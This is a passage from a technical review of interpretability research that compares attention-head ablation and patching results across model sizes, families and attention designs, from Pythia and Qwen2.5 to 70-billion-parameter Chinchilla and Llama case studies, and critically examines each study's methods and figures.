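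| Parameters | Heads removed | Share of all heads | Induction heads | Random heads | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.13 billion | 12 of 144 | 8.3% | −22.6% | +17.0% | 39.6 |
| 0.5 billion | 30 of 480 | 6.3% | −14.6% | −4.2% | 10.4 |
| 1 billion | 30 of 720 | 4.2% | −19.5% | −4.0% | 15.5 |

Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads at every size, but the difference doesn't grow with size. The largest difference depends on a 17 per cent improvement from removing random heads, which Sabry and Belz attribute to noise or a regularising effect. The share of heads removed was also twice as large in the smallest model as in the largest. Many of the heads chosen for removal were hardly induction heads, since only 3 of the 12 in the smallest model and 12 of the 30 in the largest had a positive induction score.

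At the two smaller sizes, practice on repeated sequences produced induction heads in earlier layers. But removing the induction heads hurt all the models with this practice less than it hurt the models trained on natural text. A model can therefore have a prominent attention pattern without depending on it much, perhaps because several heads do the same thing. The highest induction scores fell from nearly 1 in the smaller models to below 0.5 at 1 billion parameters. Sabry and Belz suggest that a wider model may spread copying over more heads, so that each one scores lower. If so, a fixed cut-off on the score would miss more of these heads as models grow.

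Sabry and Belz's result at 1 billion parameters seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy in larger models. One reason is that Sabry and Belz didn't exclude induction heads that are also FV heads. When Yin and Steinhardt didn't exclude them, they also found that ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating random ones.

The amount of training may be another reason. Sabry and Belz trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20 billion tokens for their largest model, which has 1 billion parameters. In Pythia, FV heads became strong at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens at 2.1 million per step. If FV heads need a similar amount of text in other models, Sabry and Belz's largest model finished training before it could develop them and would still have depended on induction heads. Neither study tests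 this explanation, which would mean that the balance between the two kinds of head depends on training as well as size.

### A spectral method

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, ranks heads by how varied their outputs are, without using labels or gradients. The idea is that a head that writes much the same thing on every prompt can't be responding to what the prompt contains. The first step is to collect a head's outputs at one position over many prompts and find the main directions along which they lie. If pᵢ is the share of the outputs' total squared length along direction i, the participation ratio is

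PR = exp(−the sum over i of pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The ratio is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction and 2 if they divide equally between two. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 1.4. Xu adds up how much the ratio exceeds 1 at successive points in training, so a head ranks highly if its output stays varied for a long time. This requires saved checkpoints, which many models don't have.

The ranking identifies heads that respond to content but doesn't show what they respond to. Xu therefore adds a second step that selects heads by their attention pattern. For induction, it measures how much more a head attends to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence than to other positions, and keeps heads with a ratio of at least 50. The printed formula can't give a ratio above 255 on the 256-token test sequences, but the reported ratios for some patterns are in the millions. The calculation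 presumably divides by the attention the head actually gives to other positions.

The third step compares removing the chosen heads with removing random heads from the same layers. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 synthetic induction prompts. Xu chose the six GPT-2 heads by the spectral ranking and the others by attention pattern.

| Model | Heads removed | Normal accuracy | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed |
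| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 6 of 144 | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 11 of 384 | 3.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, but it uses only about 1 billion of them for each token. It has no more heads than OLMo 1B, so it isn't much of a test of how the method would do in an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

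The results are fragile because normal accuracy was low. OLMo 1B got about 20 of the 2,000 prompts right before the ablation and one afterwards. In OLMoE, removing random heads eliminated nearly three-quarters of the correct answers, so the effect was not very specific to the chosen heads. The results for random heads also vary a great deal. With a larger set of heads in Pythia 1B, one random draw raised accuracy from 4 to 36 per cent, while eight others averaged 8 per cent. A continuous measure such as the logit difference would have been a safer basis for comparing models.

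Xu concludes that induction circuits stay at between 3 and 11 heads as models grow, but the count depends on the cut-off. In Pythia-1B, lowering the required ratio from 50 to 30 increases the number of heads from 3 to 6, and lowering it to 10 increases the number to 11, with a little more damage each time. Pythia-1B also has only a third as many heads as Pythia-410M, so a smaller circuit is unsurprising.

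The spectral ranking became less useful in the larger models. Removing its top six heads eliminated 95 per cent of the correct answers in GPT-2 but only 43 per cent in Pythia-410M, where the ranking's top 30 included 3 of the 11 induction heads. In the 1-billion-parameter models, its top heads were mostly general-purpose heads in the first two layers, but the attention-pattern step still found heads whose removal stopped the models from copying. So attention scores still identify heads that matter for induction in models of up to about 1 billion parameters, even if few-shot accuracy depends more on other heads.

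Xu also claims that a constant 17 to 19 per cent of heads do specialised work across an eightfold range of sizes, but the table behind this claim covers only three models, from 124 to 410 million parameters, a 3.3-fold range. Xu classified the top 30 of 144 heads or the top 80 of 384, which is 20.8 per cent in both cases. The result therefore could not exceed 20.8 per cent, and it was only a little lower because most of the top heads fitted some category. A separate count of heads with unusually high induction scores gave about 18 per cent in two Pythia models, but 4.7 per cent in OLMo 1B and 27.3 per cent in OLMoE.

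### What else changes with size

Several other things change with the number of parameters, including what the model can do, and each can produce an apparent trend. If a small model's few-shot accuracy is already low, ablation can't lower it much, so any two ablations will look similar when researchers measure the damage in percentage points. This may explain part of the widening gap that Yin and Steinhardt found. The two smaller Chinchilla models are an extreme case because they can't do the task at all. Dividing the damage by each model's normal accuracy, as Sabry and Belz do, partly corrects for small models' lower accuracy but amplifies noise when that accuracy is low.

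The number of heads also changes across model sizes, but it doesn't always increase with the number of parameters, as Pythia 1B shows. Researchers can remove the same number of heads from each model, the same share, or enough heads to remove the same contribution, and these choices can produce different trends. Removing 2 per cent of heads removes one from Pythia-70M and about 20 from Pythia-6.9B. If the behaviour depends on five heads in both, the larger model will seem to depend much more on its top heads. Nam and colleagues found no consistent trend with size using learned gates, which don't require a fixed number of heads.

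Self-repair also complicates comparisons across model sizes. Gupta and colleagues found that much more of the damage reached the output in Pythia models of 2.8 billion parameters and above than in smaller ones. If this also holds for few-shot tasks, removing FV heads would do more damage in larger models even if those heads contributed no more than in smaller ones. But weaker self-repair should also increase the damage from removing induction heads, and in larger models that damage was instead closer to the damage from removing random heads. So self-repair could explain both results only if it changes with model size differently for FV heads and induction heads.

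A single model may not be representative of other models its size. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, changing only the random seed, on a task of recalling a codeword from earlier in the text. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent, while removing every head in the last two layers barely changed it. In another run, removing four heads in the last two layers lowered accuracy from 53 to 27 per cent. With only one trained model per size, researchers can't tell whether such a difference comes from size or from the random seed.

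## Comparisons across model families and attention designs

A head's number identifies it only within its own model, so researchers who study several models compare the depth of the important heads, what those heads do, how many of them a behaviour depends on, or how well the same ranking method works in each model.

Comparing the depth of heads across models is most informative when the heads do the same job. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) removed heads one at a time and tested whether a model could still look up an entry in a list of 20 pairs. In ordinary transformers such as Llama, the heads that mattered most were mainly in the upper layers. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, though it scored heads for retrieval instead of removing them. Only a few heads had high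 scores, and most of them were in later layers.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares attention maps to match individual heads between models that differ only in their random seed. The maps can be compared directly because their rows and columns refer to the same tokens. This is usually not true of models from different families, which split text into different tokens, unless researchers choose words that the models split the same way.

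### Heads needed for 80 per cent damage

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of attention designs. It covers three Pythia models, which use MHA, and three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA and so share keys and values between heads. The tasks were identifying the indirect object, copying from repeated random tokens (induction), and completing facts such as "The capital of France is". Venkatesh ranked the heads, removed them in order and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80 per cent of the performance. For facts, Venkatesh made this count twice, once with all the facts a model knew and once with only those that all three models in its family knew.

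| Model | Heads in total | Indirect object | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts the family shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than model size. Most large deployed models share keys and values in some way, so if Venkatesh is right, they may be easier to analyse than researchers assume.

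The comparison includes only one model family for each attention design, however many sizes it covers. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The prompts for facts differed too, with plain completions for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen2.5. A cleaner test would change only the attention design. Ainslie and colleagues made GQA models by converting MHA ones, so a researcher could count the heads that matter in one model before and after conversion.

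### What counts as one head

Venkatesh removed a head by zeroing its values. In a GQA model, this disables every query head that uses those values. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and four sets of keys and values, so one removal disables seven query heads. One removal also disables seven query heads in the 0.5B model, and six in the 1.5B model.

The published lists of top heads fit this explanation. In each Qwen2.5 model, the five highest-scoring heads for the indirect-object task are adjacent heads in one layer and belong to the same group. In the 1.5B model, for example, they are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, and heads 6 to 11 share one set of keys and values. Removing any one of these heads probably disabled all six.

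Counting query heads changes the comparison a great deal. For indirect objects, Qwen2.5 loses six or seven query heads before reaching 80 per cent damage, while Pythia loses two to five. For induction, the Qwen2.5 counts are at most 14, 36 and 42, against 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models. The Qwen2.5 counts are upper limits because two removals may hit the same group. In most of the fact comparisons, Qwen2.5 still loses far fewer heads than Pythia, but Pythia-6.9B lost only four on the facts it answered correctly.

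Deleting one query head's block of the output matrix at a time would make the counts comparable.

### The bottleneck in layer 0

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive group is in layer 0 and ranks first for both indirect objects and facts. These tasks have little in common, so the group may be as general as the layer-0 heads in Huang's audit seemed to be. The size of the effect also suggests this. If removing the group only deleted information about the right name, the logit difference should fall towards zero. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell from 1.37 to −1.03, so the wrong name then had the higher logit.

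As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle layers, which did no damage. This rules out the possibility that removing any head would break the task, but it doesn't test whether the layer-0 group matters equally for unrelated text.

An experiment on a newer Qwen model shows why that test is needed. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) zeroed what the first three layers of Qwen3.5-9B pass between positions. The model's accuracy at looking up a value in a short dictionary fell from 100 per cent to 0. But its perplexity on Wikipedia text (higher means worse prediction) also rose, from 10.6 to 1,059, so the model had lost far more than the ability to look things up. When they instead replaced the three layers with a simple linear function of each token, accuracy returned to 100 per cent and perplexity fell to 44.7. This suggests that, for the lookup task, the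 early layers had done little more than pass on each token's identity and position.

Other families also have heads that serve many tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belong to the circuits for all six tasks it studied, and one behaves as an attention sink. Quirke's results are some evidence for more specialized heads. In an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a set of heads led by one in layer 0 affected clock-time prompts much more than other prompts. Measuring perplexity after Venkatesh's ablation would show how general the bottleneck is.

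A general bottleneck would also explain why Venkatesh found GQA circuits more stable, since heads needed for every prompt would stay at the top whatever the facts. The top heads in Qwen2.5 stayed the same on both sets of facts, whereas those in the larger Pythia models changed. The two sets were also more alike for Qwen2.5. The shared facts made up 70 to 86 per cent of each Qwen2.5 model's known facts, but 32 per cent for Pythia-1.4B and 24 per cent for Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-160M, where the figure was 92 per cent, the count was 135 on both sets.

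### Does design matter more than size?

The effect of size is also unclear in the Pythia results. On the facts that each model knew, the number of heads in the circuit fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as the models grew. But larger models know more obscure facts, so size and difficulty change together in this series. On the shared facts, the number went from 135 to 50 to 93, while its share of all heads fell from 94 to 13 to 9 per cent, so the number and the share would support opposite conclusions about the two larger models. A "circuit" of 135 of the smallest model's 144 heads means only that ranking the heads did not isolate a small set.

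For Qwen2.5, Venkatesh describes a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In one passage, the 0.5B model needs eight head removals on facts and the larger models need one, but the results table and another passage give one removal for all three models. If the table is right, only the location of the top head changed, from layer 4 to layer 0.

Removing all the heads in a layer gives a fairer comparison, because it doesn't depend on how heads share values. Removing the heads in layer 0 lowered accuracy on facts by 97.2 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 92.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Venkatesh reports the same figures for removing a single key-value head, so it is unclear whether the rest of the layer contributed. In the two larger Pythia models, removing any one layer's heads lowered accuracy on the shared facts by at most 30 per cent. The families do differ, but GQA alone can't explain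 the difference. Qwen2.5-0.5B also uses GQA, and removing its layer 0 heads lowered accuracy by only 36.4 per cent. Pythia-6.9B uses MHA, yet it lost all its accuracy on the harder set of facts when Venkatesh removed the heads in layer 16.

The induction counts conflict with other measurements of the same family. Venkatesh reports that Pythia-160M has no working induction heads, since its loss on the repeated tokens was worse than chance. But when Xu removed two heads from that model, its accuracy on similar prompts fell from 4.7 to 0.05 per cent. One of those heads is in layer 8, where one head also stands out in Venkatesh's attention scores. In larger Pythia models, Xu had to remove at most 11 heads to stop the copying, while Venkatesh had to remove 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The two studies used different outcome measures. Venkatesh also scored induction heads by their attention weights, and if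 the heads were removed in that order, a poor ranking would raise the count even if only a few heads were responsible for the copying.

Concentration also varies between models with the same attention design. In Xu's tests, two very selective heads accounted for nearly all of the measured induction in OLMo 1B, compared with four in OLMoE and about six in Pythia 1B. The exact numbers are uncertain, but a threefold difference among MHA models makes it harder to attribute a difference between Pythia and Qwen2.5 to attention design.

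### Llama 3 and Mistral

Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two GQA models of nearly the same shape, provide another check. Both have 32 layers with 32 query heads each, and four query heads share each set of keys and values. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, masked every head in the instruction-tuned versions and measured how much the loss rose on mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

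In Llama 3, the most important heads were in layers 11 to 14 and in the earliest and final layers, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 made almost no difference. In Mistral, importance was more evenly spread, with the critical heads in layers 0 to 5. Fewer than 20 per cent of heads had high scores in either model. Sheth and colleagues describe these patterns from heat maps and do not report how concentrated importance was in each model. Neither GQA nor the number of heads can explain the contrast.

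They used the scores to decide which weights to delete. They multiplied each weight's size by a factor between 1 and 10 that depended on its head's score, then deleted the weights with the smallest products first. Wanda, the method they compared against, multiplies a weight's size by the strength of its usual input. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Weights deleted | Llama 3, head scores | Llama 3, Wanda | Mistral, head scores | Mistral, Wanda |
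| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.1% | 81.1% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| 10% | 74.2% | 68.7% | 34.2% | 34.0% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 43.9% | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| 50% | 30.1% | 8.5% | 52.6% | 44.7% |

At 10 and 20 per cent, the head scores helped much more in Llama 3 than in Mistral. Sheth and colleagues suggest that when importance is evenly spread, the method has smaller differences between heads to use. But on grade-school mathematics at 20 per cent, Wanda beat the head scores in Llama 3 by 72.1 to 65.4. At 50 per cent, the head scores beat Wanda on all three benchmarks in Mistral, but in Llama 3 using them made performance nearly collapse on two of the three.

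These accuracies are also too erratic to support fine distinctions. Mistral scored 34 per cent with a tenth of its weights removed and 52.6 per cent with half removed, which is hard to explain except by noise or a problem with how answers were scored. The method also applied each layer's average head score to that layer's MLP weights, so the pruning results depend on much more than the ranking of heads, and the head scores are better evidence about model families.

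The relative depth of the important heads is less consistent here than it was for retrieval. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, argue that abstract reasoning forms mainly in the middle layers. They ranked heads by how their activity combines with that of other heads over time, and in Qwen3-8B the heads that combined the most information were in the middle of the model. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the top-ranked heads did more damage than removing random ones. The critical heads that Sheth and colleagues found early in Mistral don't easily fit this account, but their score includes anything a head does for the answer, such as reading the question, so those heads may not be doing the reasoning itself.

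### One ranking in 17 models

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested the same rankings in far more models to find out whether the heads that resemble human brain activity are also the ones a model depends on. The brain data came from earlier EEG recordings of people completing abstract patterns. The models did a text version, in which "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" should continue with "risk". The 17 models ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters and were seven Llama models, eight Qwen2.5 models, Microsoft's Phi-4, and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further.

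They ranked the heads of each model in three ways. The patching score is a version of the function-vector score. The concept score measures how consistently a head's output reflects the abstract pattern when the words and answer format change. The brain score measures how closely the differences between a head's outputs for the eight patterns match the differences between the EEG responses.

The patching score was estimated by attribution patching in most models, and the estimate was checked against full patching in Llama-3.1-70B. The estimated and real effects had a correlation of 0.983, and the two lists of the top 20 heads shared 19. Across all 5,120 heads, however, the rank correlation was only 0.60. A few heads with large effects can produce a high ordinary correlation even when the order of the rest is unreliable. The estimate was therefore good enough to choose the top heads in this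 model, but the check doesn't cover the other 16 models.

The researchers then removed heads in ranked order and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing heads at random. The table gives the largest extra loss on average over the models. The last column gives the number of models in which removing heads by a ranking did more damage than random removal, on average over the first 30 per cent of heads.

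| Ranking | Largest extra loss (points) | Heads removed at that point | Worse than random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patching score | 42.6 | 12.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Concept score | 20.7 | 19.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% | 15 of 17 |

The patching score succeeded in every model, which is the best evidence here that a ranking method carries over between families. The random sets were not matched by layer, as the researchers note, so some of the score's advantage over them could come from choosing influential layers. Normal accuracy ranged from 25.0 to 87.5 per cent across the models, so it had less room to fall in the weaker ones.

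The intervention suits GQA better than Venkatesh's did, because it zeroes each query head separately before the output matrix. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 125 heads, or 2.4 per cent of the total, reduced accuracy from 71.5 per cent to below the chance level of 25 per cent. The behaviour is therefore concentrated in a small share of heads, but it doesn't depend on a single one. The task differs from Venkatesh's, and a model this large may also differ from Qwen2.5-7B.

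The relationships between the rankings were less consistent across model families. The correlation between brain score and patching score was close to zero in every model. The correlation between brain score and concept score was positive in all the Llama models, at 0.10 to 0.33. In Qwen2.5, it was positive in the base models (0.02 to 0.21) but negative in the instruction-tuned ones (−0.21 to −0.04). Instruction tuning may have changed the heads, but the researchers also gave the tuned models raw text without the chat format they were trained to use. In a separate test on Llama-3.3-70B, adding that format raised accuracy from 84.5 to 91.0 per cent.

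The study also shows that an attention pattern can appear in every model family and still matter little. Grouping the most brain-like heads by their attention maps produced a "novelty" group in all 17 models, whose heads attended to the symbol that occurred only once, which people also looked at. Yet removing heads in order of their resemblance to this pattern usually did less damage than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was still 63.5 per cent after the top 800 were removed, but fell below 50 per cent after 800 random heads were removed. Matching heads between families by their attention maps alone would therefore have overstated the importance of the novelty heads.

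### What the evidence covers

The main head-level experiments cover the following families and designs.

| Design | Models | Evidence about heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate keys and values (MHA) | GPT-2 (0.08–1.6B), Pythia (0.07–12B), OPT (0.35B and 1.3B), GPT-J 6B, Llama 2 7B, OLMo 1B, Chinchilla (7B and 70B) | Full sweeps, patching, circuits, gradient estimates, size series |
| Shared keys and values (mainly GQA) | Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 (1–70B), Qwen2.5 (0.5–72B), Qwen3 (1.7–32B), Gemma 3 (1–27B), Mistral 7B, Phi-4 14B, OLMo 3.1 32B | Patching scores, learned gates, comparisons of rankings, ablation |
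| Mixture of experts | OLMoE 1B-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Ablation in OLMoE, retrieval scores in Qwen3 |
| Compressed keys and values | DeepSeek-V2 and V3 use this design | Little or none |
| Attention mixed with linear or recurrent layers | Zamba2, RecurrentGemma, Jamba, Qwen3.5, Granite 4.0-H | Head removal in the first three, whole blocks in the last two |

Pinier and colleagues' 17 models come from three lines of development, and a base model and its tuned version share most of what they learned. A result that holds in all 17 is therefore closer to three independent confirmations than to 17. Most of the detailed circuits, in which researchers traced what each head reads and writes, come from GPT-2 small and Pythia, which both use MHA.

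Results from dense GQA models, which use all their parameters for every token, are most likely to carry over to other dense GQA models. Several current open-weight designs differ from these in their MLPs, how they store keys and values, or the attention itself.

A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, in each layer and sends each token through a few of them. Its attention heads work as they do in other models, so researchers can remove them in the same way. Sheth and colleagues found that their pruning method seemed to do worse than Wanda in one such model, though they give no figures. They suggest that a head's importance changes with the experts a token reaches. The retrieval scores in *Full Attention Strikes Back* were highly consistent across documents, which is some evidence against that explanation. But those scores describe which tokens a head attends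 to, and the explanation concerns what happens to the head's output afterwards.

Xu ran a more direct test on OLMoE by repeating the induction ablation on ordinary web text. Removing the four induction heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. A small set of heads can therefore matter in a mixture-of-experts model, at least for copying at this model size.

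DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses a layer's keys and values into one shared vector per token. The model stores only this vector and rebuilds each head's keys and values from it, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes. Deleting a head's output should still isolate that head, but changing the stored vector would disturb every head in the layer, more than changing one shared key or value in GQA would. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), which describes itself as the first interpretability study of this design's internals, found that corrupting a token disrupts the compressed vectors mainly within three positions of that token. This result doesn't show how important any individual head is.

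Linear attention departs further from ordinary attention. A linear layer keeps a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens instead of storing keys and values for each one. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) notes that many recent open-weight models mix such layers with ordinary attention. Qwen3.5 4B has three linear layers for every attention layer, and Granite-4.0-H 1B has nine recurrent layers for every attention layer. The linear layers don't compute a softmax attention map, so rankings such as the forward norm or Reversed Attention can cover only a quarter of the layers in Qwen3.5 and a tenth in Granite.

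The attention heads that remain in hybrid models are still important. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports that RecurrentGemma and Jamba retrieved nothing once their attention was switched off, but kept near-perfect retrieval with only 15 per cent of their attention heads. Bick and colleagues found that single heads had weaker and more scattered effects in models built mainly from recurrent layers. In the hybrid Zamba2, the strongest heads were around its attention layers.

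Zeng and colleagues found that the linear layers just before an attention layer largely determine what information it retrieves, so these results don't mean that the attention heads retrieve information by themselves. In Qwen3.5-9B, they replaced the output of one block of three linear layers, at the last token only, with the output from a prompt whose question was about a different dictionary entry. The model then gave the other entry's value in 99 per cent of cases. A sweep restricted to attention heads would find the heads that retrieve the answer but miss the linear layers that determine which answer is retrieved.

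They repeated the experiment at six sizes, using several blocks together in the two largest models.

| Qwen3.5 model | Accuracy after removing the blocks | Answers changed by copying the blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8B | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 34% | 75% |

Copying shows that the blocks still influence the answer as the dense models grow, and that other layers can compensate when the blocks are missing. Removal alone therefore makes the blocks seem to become unimportant with size. In Gupta and colleagues' Pythia experiments, by contrast, the larger models compensated less for missing heads. Those experiments removed heads instead of blocks and used a different task, but the opposite trends give reason not to assume that ablation becomes more reliable with size in every family.

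## Case studies of large models

Most comparisons across sizes stop at or below 12 billion parameters, so much of the evidence about larger models comes from studies of one model at a time. These studies can show that a method runs on a large model and finds heads whose perturbation changes a behaviour, but testing whether the method works better or worse as models grow requires the same measurement at several sizes.

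### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla 70B

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tried the standard methods on a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. They took their task from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting. To do well, a model has to work out which answer is right and then give its letter. The table compares the three Chinchilla models' scores by answer letter and by answer text.

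| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model did somewhat better than chance when scored on the text of the answers, so it had learned some of them, but it couldn't match them to their letters. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with artificial questions that only require picking the option that matches a given word. The two smaller models divided their probability evenly among the four letters, and only the largest beat chance, so the study could not compare it with a smaller model that had the same skill.

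Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lack the skill because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the skill is hard to learn. If so, a small model trained on more of these questions might learn it.

Their search for the heads went as follows:

1. Run the model on 128 questions from six subjects that it does well on, and record what every head and MLP writes at the last token.
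2. Calculate each component's direct contribution to the logits of A, B, C and D.
3. Take the contribution to the right letter and subtract the average of all four. A head that adds 2.0 to the right letter and 0.4 to each of the others scores 2.0 − 0.8, or 1.2. A head that raises all four equally scores zero.
4. Keep the highest-scoring components that together supply 80 per cent of the positive total.
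5. Patch each of these with its output on a different question, and measure its total effect on the logit of that question's right letter.

Step 4 left 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs. Step 5 therefore took 45 patched runs for each pair of questions, whereas patching every head and MLP in the model would have taken 5,200. When the researchers patched all 45 at once, the model gave the other question's letter nearly as reliably as if it had read that question. These components were therefore nearly sufficient for choosing the letter, although they included only 0.6 per cent of the model's heads.

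For single components, direct and total effects agreed only in part. A component with a small total effect might not belong on the list, since later layers could be cancelling its direct contribution, but the total effects were too erratic to use as a filter. A component with a median total effect of zero could still have a large effect on some questions, and when the right answer was B, almost every component had a negative effect. Lieberum and colleagues could not explain this, though they suspect that backup components distorted the results. They kept all 45 components, so some may be false positives.

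The shortlist could also have missed important heads. Head 18 of layer 24, whose effect comes mostly through later heads, made the list only because it has some direct effect too. The researchers looked for others like it by using path patching on the inputs to the heads that select the letter. Six heads, including head 18, stood out. Three attend to the end of the right answer's text, and the other three seem to amplify the signal.

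### How far the explanation went

Lieberum and colleagues grouped the 32 heads by their attention weights, multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at that position so that attention sinks had little effect. "Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right answer and copy it into the prediction. "Single letter" heads each attend mostly to the same label whatever the right answer is, so most of them can't identify the right answer on their own. A third group attends to all four labels about equally, and a fourth attends to the last few tokens of the prompt.

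The correct-letter heads were the most promising to explain. Their queries and keys have 128 dimensions, but the researchers could reduce the part that distinguishes the answers to three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item", and changed the prompts to test this.

Neither changing the punctuation between the options nor removing the introductory sentence made a significant difference. When A, B, C and D were replaced with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore use something like list position, but also something specific to the usual letters. A test with the labels 1 to 4 was uninformative because Chinchilla did the task badly even without intervention.

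The methods for finding heads scaled to 70 billion parameters better than the explanation of those heads generalised to new labels. The researchers also traced only the last part of the circuit and did not establish how the model identifies the right answer.

### Filter heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picks an item from a list, such as the only fruit. They copied a head's query from the last token of a prompt that asks for a fruit into a prompt that asks for a vehicle from another list. If the query carries the instruction "find a fruit", the head should attend to the fruit in the second list.

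Patching one head was often too weak to change the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute this to other filter heads and to backup mechanisms that counteract the change. They therefore trained masks on all the heads at once, much as Yan and colleagues did for gender bias. The masks selected 79 heads for the basic task, about 1.5 per cent of the total. Copying the queries of these heads made the model prefer the intended item in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.2 per cent for the same number of function-vector heads and none for random heads.

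They then removed the selected heads by letting the last token attend only to the first token of the prompt in those heads. The model had answered all the test prompts correctly before the heads were removed.

| Task | Heads removed | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Choose it from lettered options | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
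| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The contrast on the first four tasks is among the clearest for any large model. But the filter heads cluster in the middle layers, so if the random heads came from the whole model, they are a weaker control than Huang's layer-matched sets. Guessing among the options would score higher than 0.4 per cent, which suggests that removing the heads did more than hide the answer. Counting and checking for a match seem to rely mostly on something other than the filter heads.

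The result also depends on whether the question comes before or after the list. In these prompts it came after. When it came first, copying the queries had almost no effect, because the model could mark each item as a match or not while reading the list. When the researchers planted the mark on a different item, the model chose that item, which supports this explanation. The same model can therefore do the task with or without relying on these heads, and a ranking made with one prompt order may fail with the other.

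Pinier and colleagues also found, on a different task, that a small share of heads in Llama-3.1-70B has a large effect. Together, the studies suggest that head-level methods still work at 70 billion parameters. They used different tasks, interventions and ways of choosing heads, so comparing them with one another or with the Pythia studies doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

### A prediction tested in Gemma 4 31B

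The case studies above looked for heads on the task of interest. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, asked whether a head's behaviour on English text predicts its importance for tasks without any language. Bektursun scored each of the 192 heads in layers 24 to 29 of Google's Gemma 4 31B on how strongly it attends to matching words in 95 English sentences. Bektursun then kept these six layers frozen and trained small input and output layers around them so that they could process strings of bits.

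Bektursun zeroed one head at a time on four tasks, including copying bits and adding binary numbers. Five heads had the largest or second-largest effect on at least one task, and four of them were among the top 38 by the English score. The probability that at least four of the five would rank that high by chance is about 0.006. The paper's headline figure of 0.0013 leaves out the fifth head, which ranked 114th.

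The next test was a control task in which a simulated robot has to manipulate two cubes. The controller contained only one of Gemma's layers, layer 26, with 488 million frozen parameters and trained parts around it. Zeroing head 28, one of the four predicted heads, lowered the success rate from 63.3 to 10.0 per cent over 30 attempts. Zeroing head 5, which has a low English score, lowered it to 46.7 per cent. The drop in percentage points was therefore 3.2 times as large for the predicted head, but this ratio shrinks under fairer comparisons. The second row of the table is calculated from the published figures.

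| Comparison for head 28 | Ratio of damage |
| --- | --- |
| Head 5, one trained controller | 3.2 |
| Average head in the layer, same controller | 2.1 |
| Head 5, mean of five trained controllers | 1.8 |
| A head with a similarly large output matrix | 1.2 |

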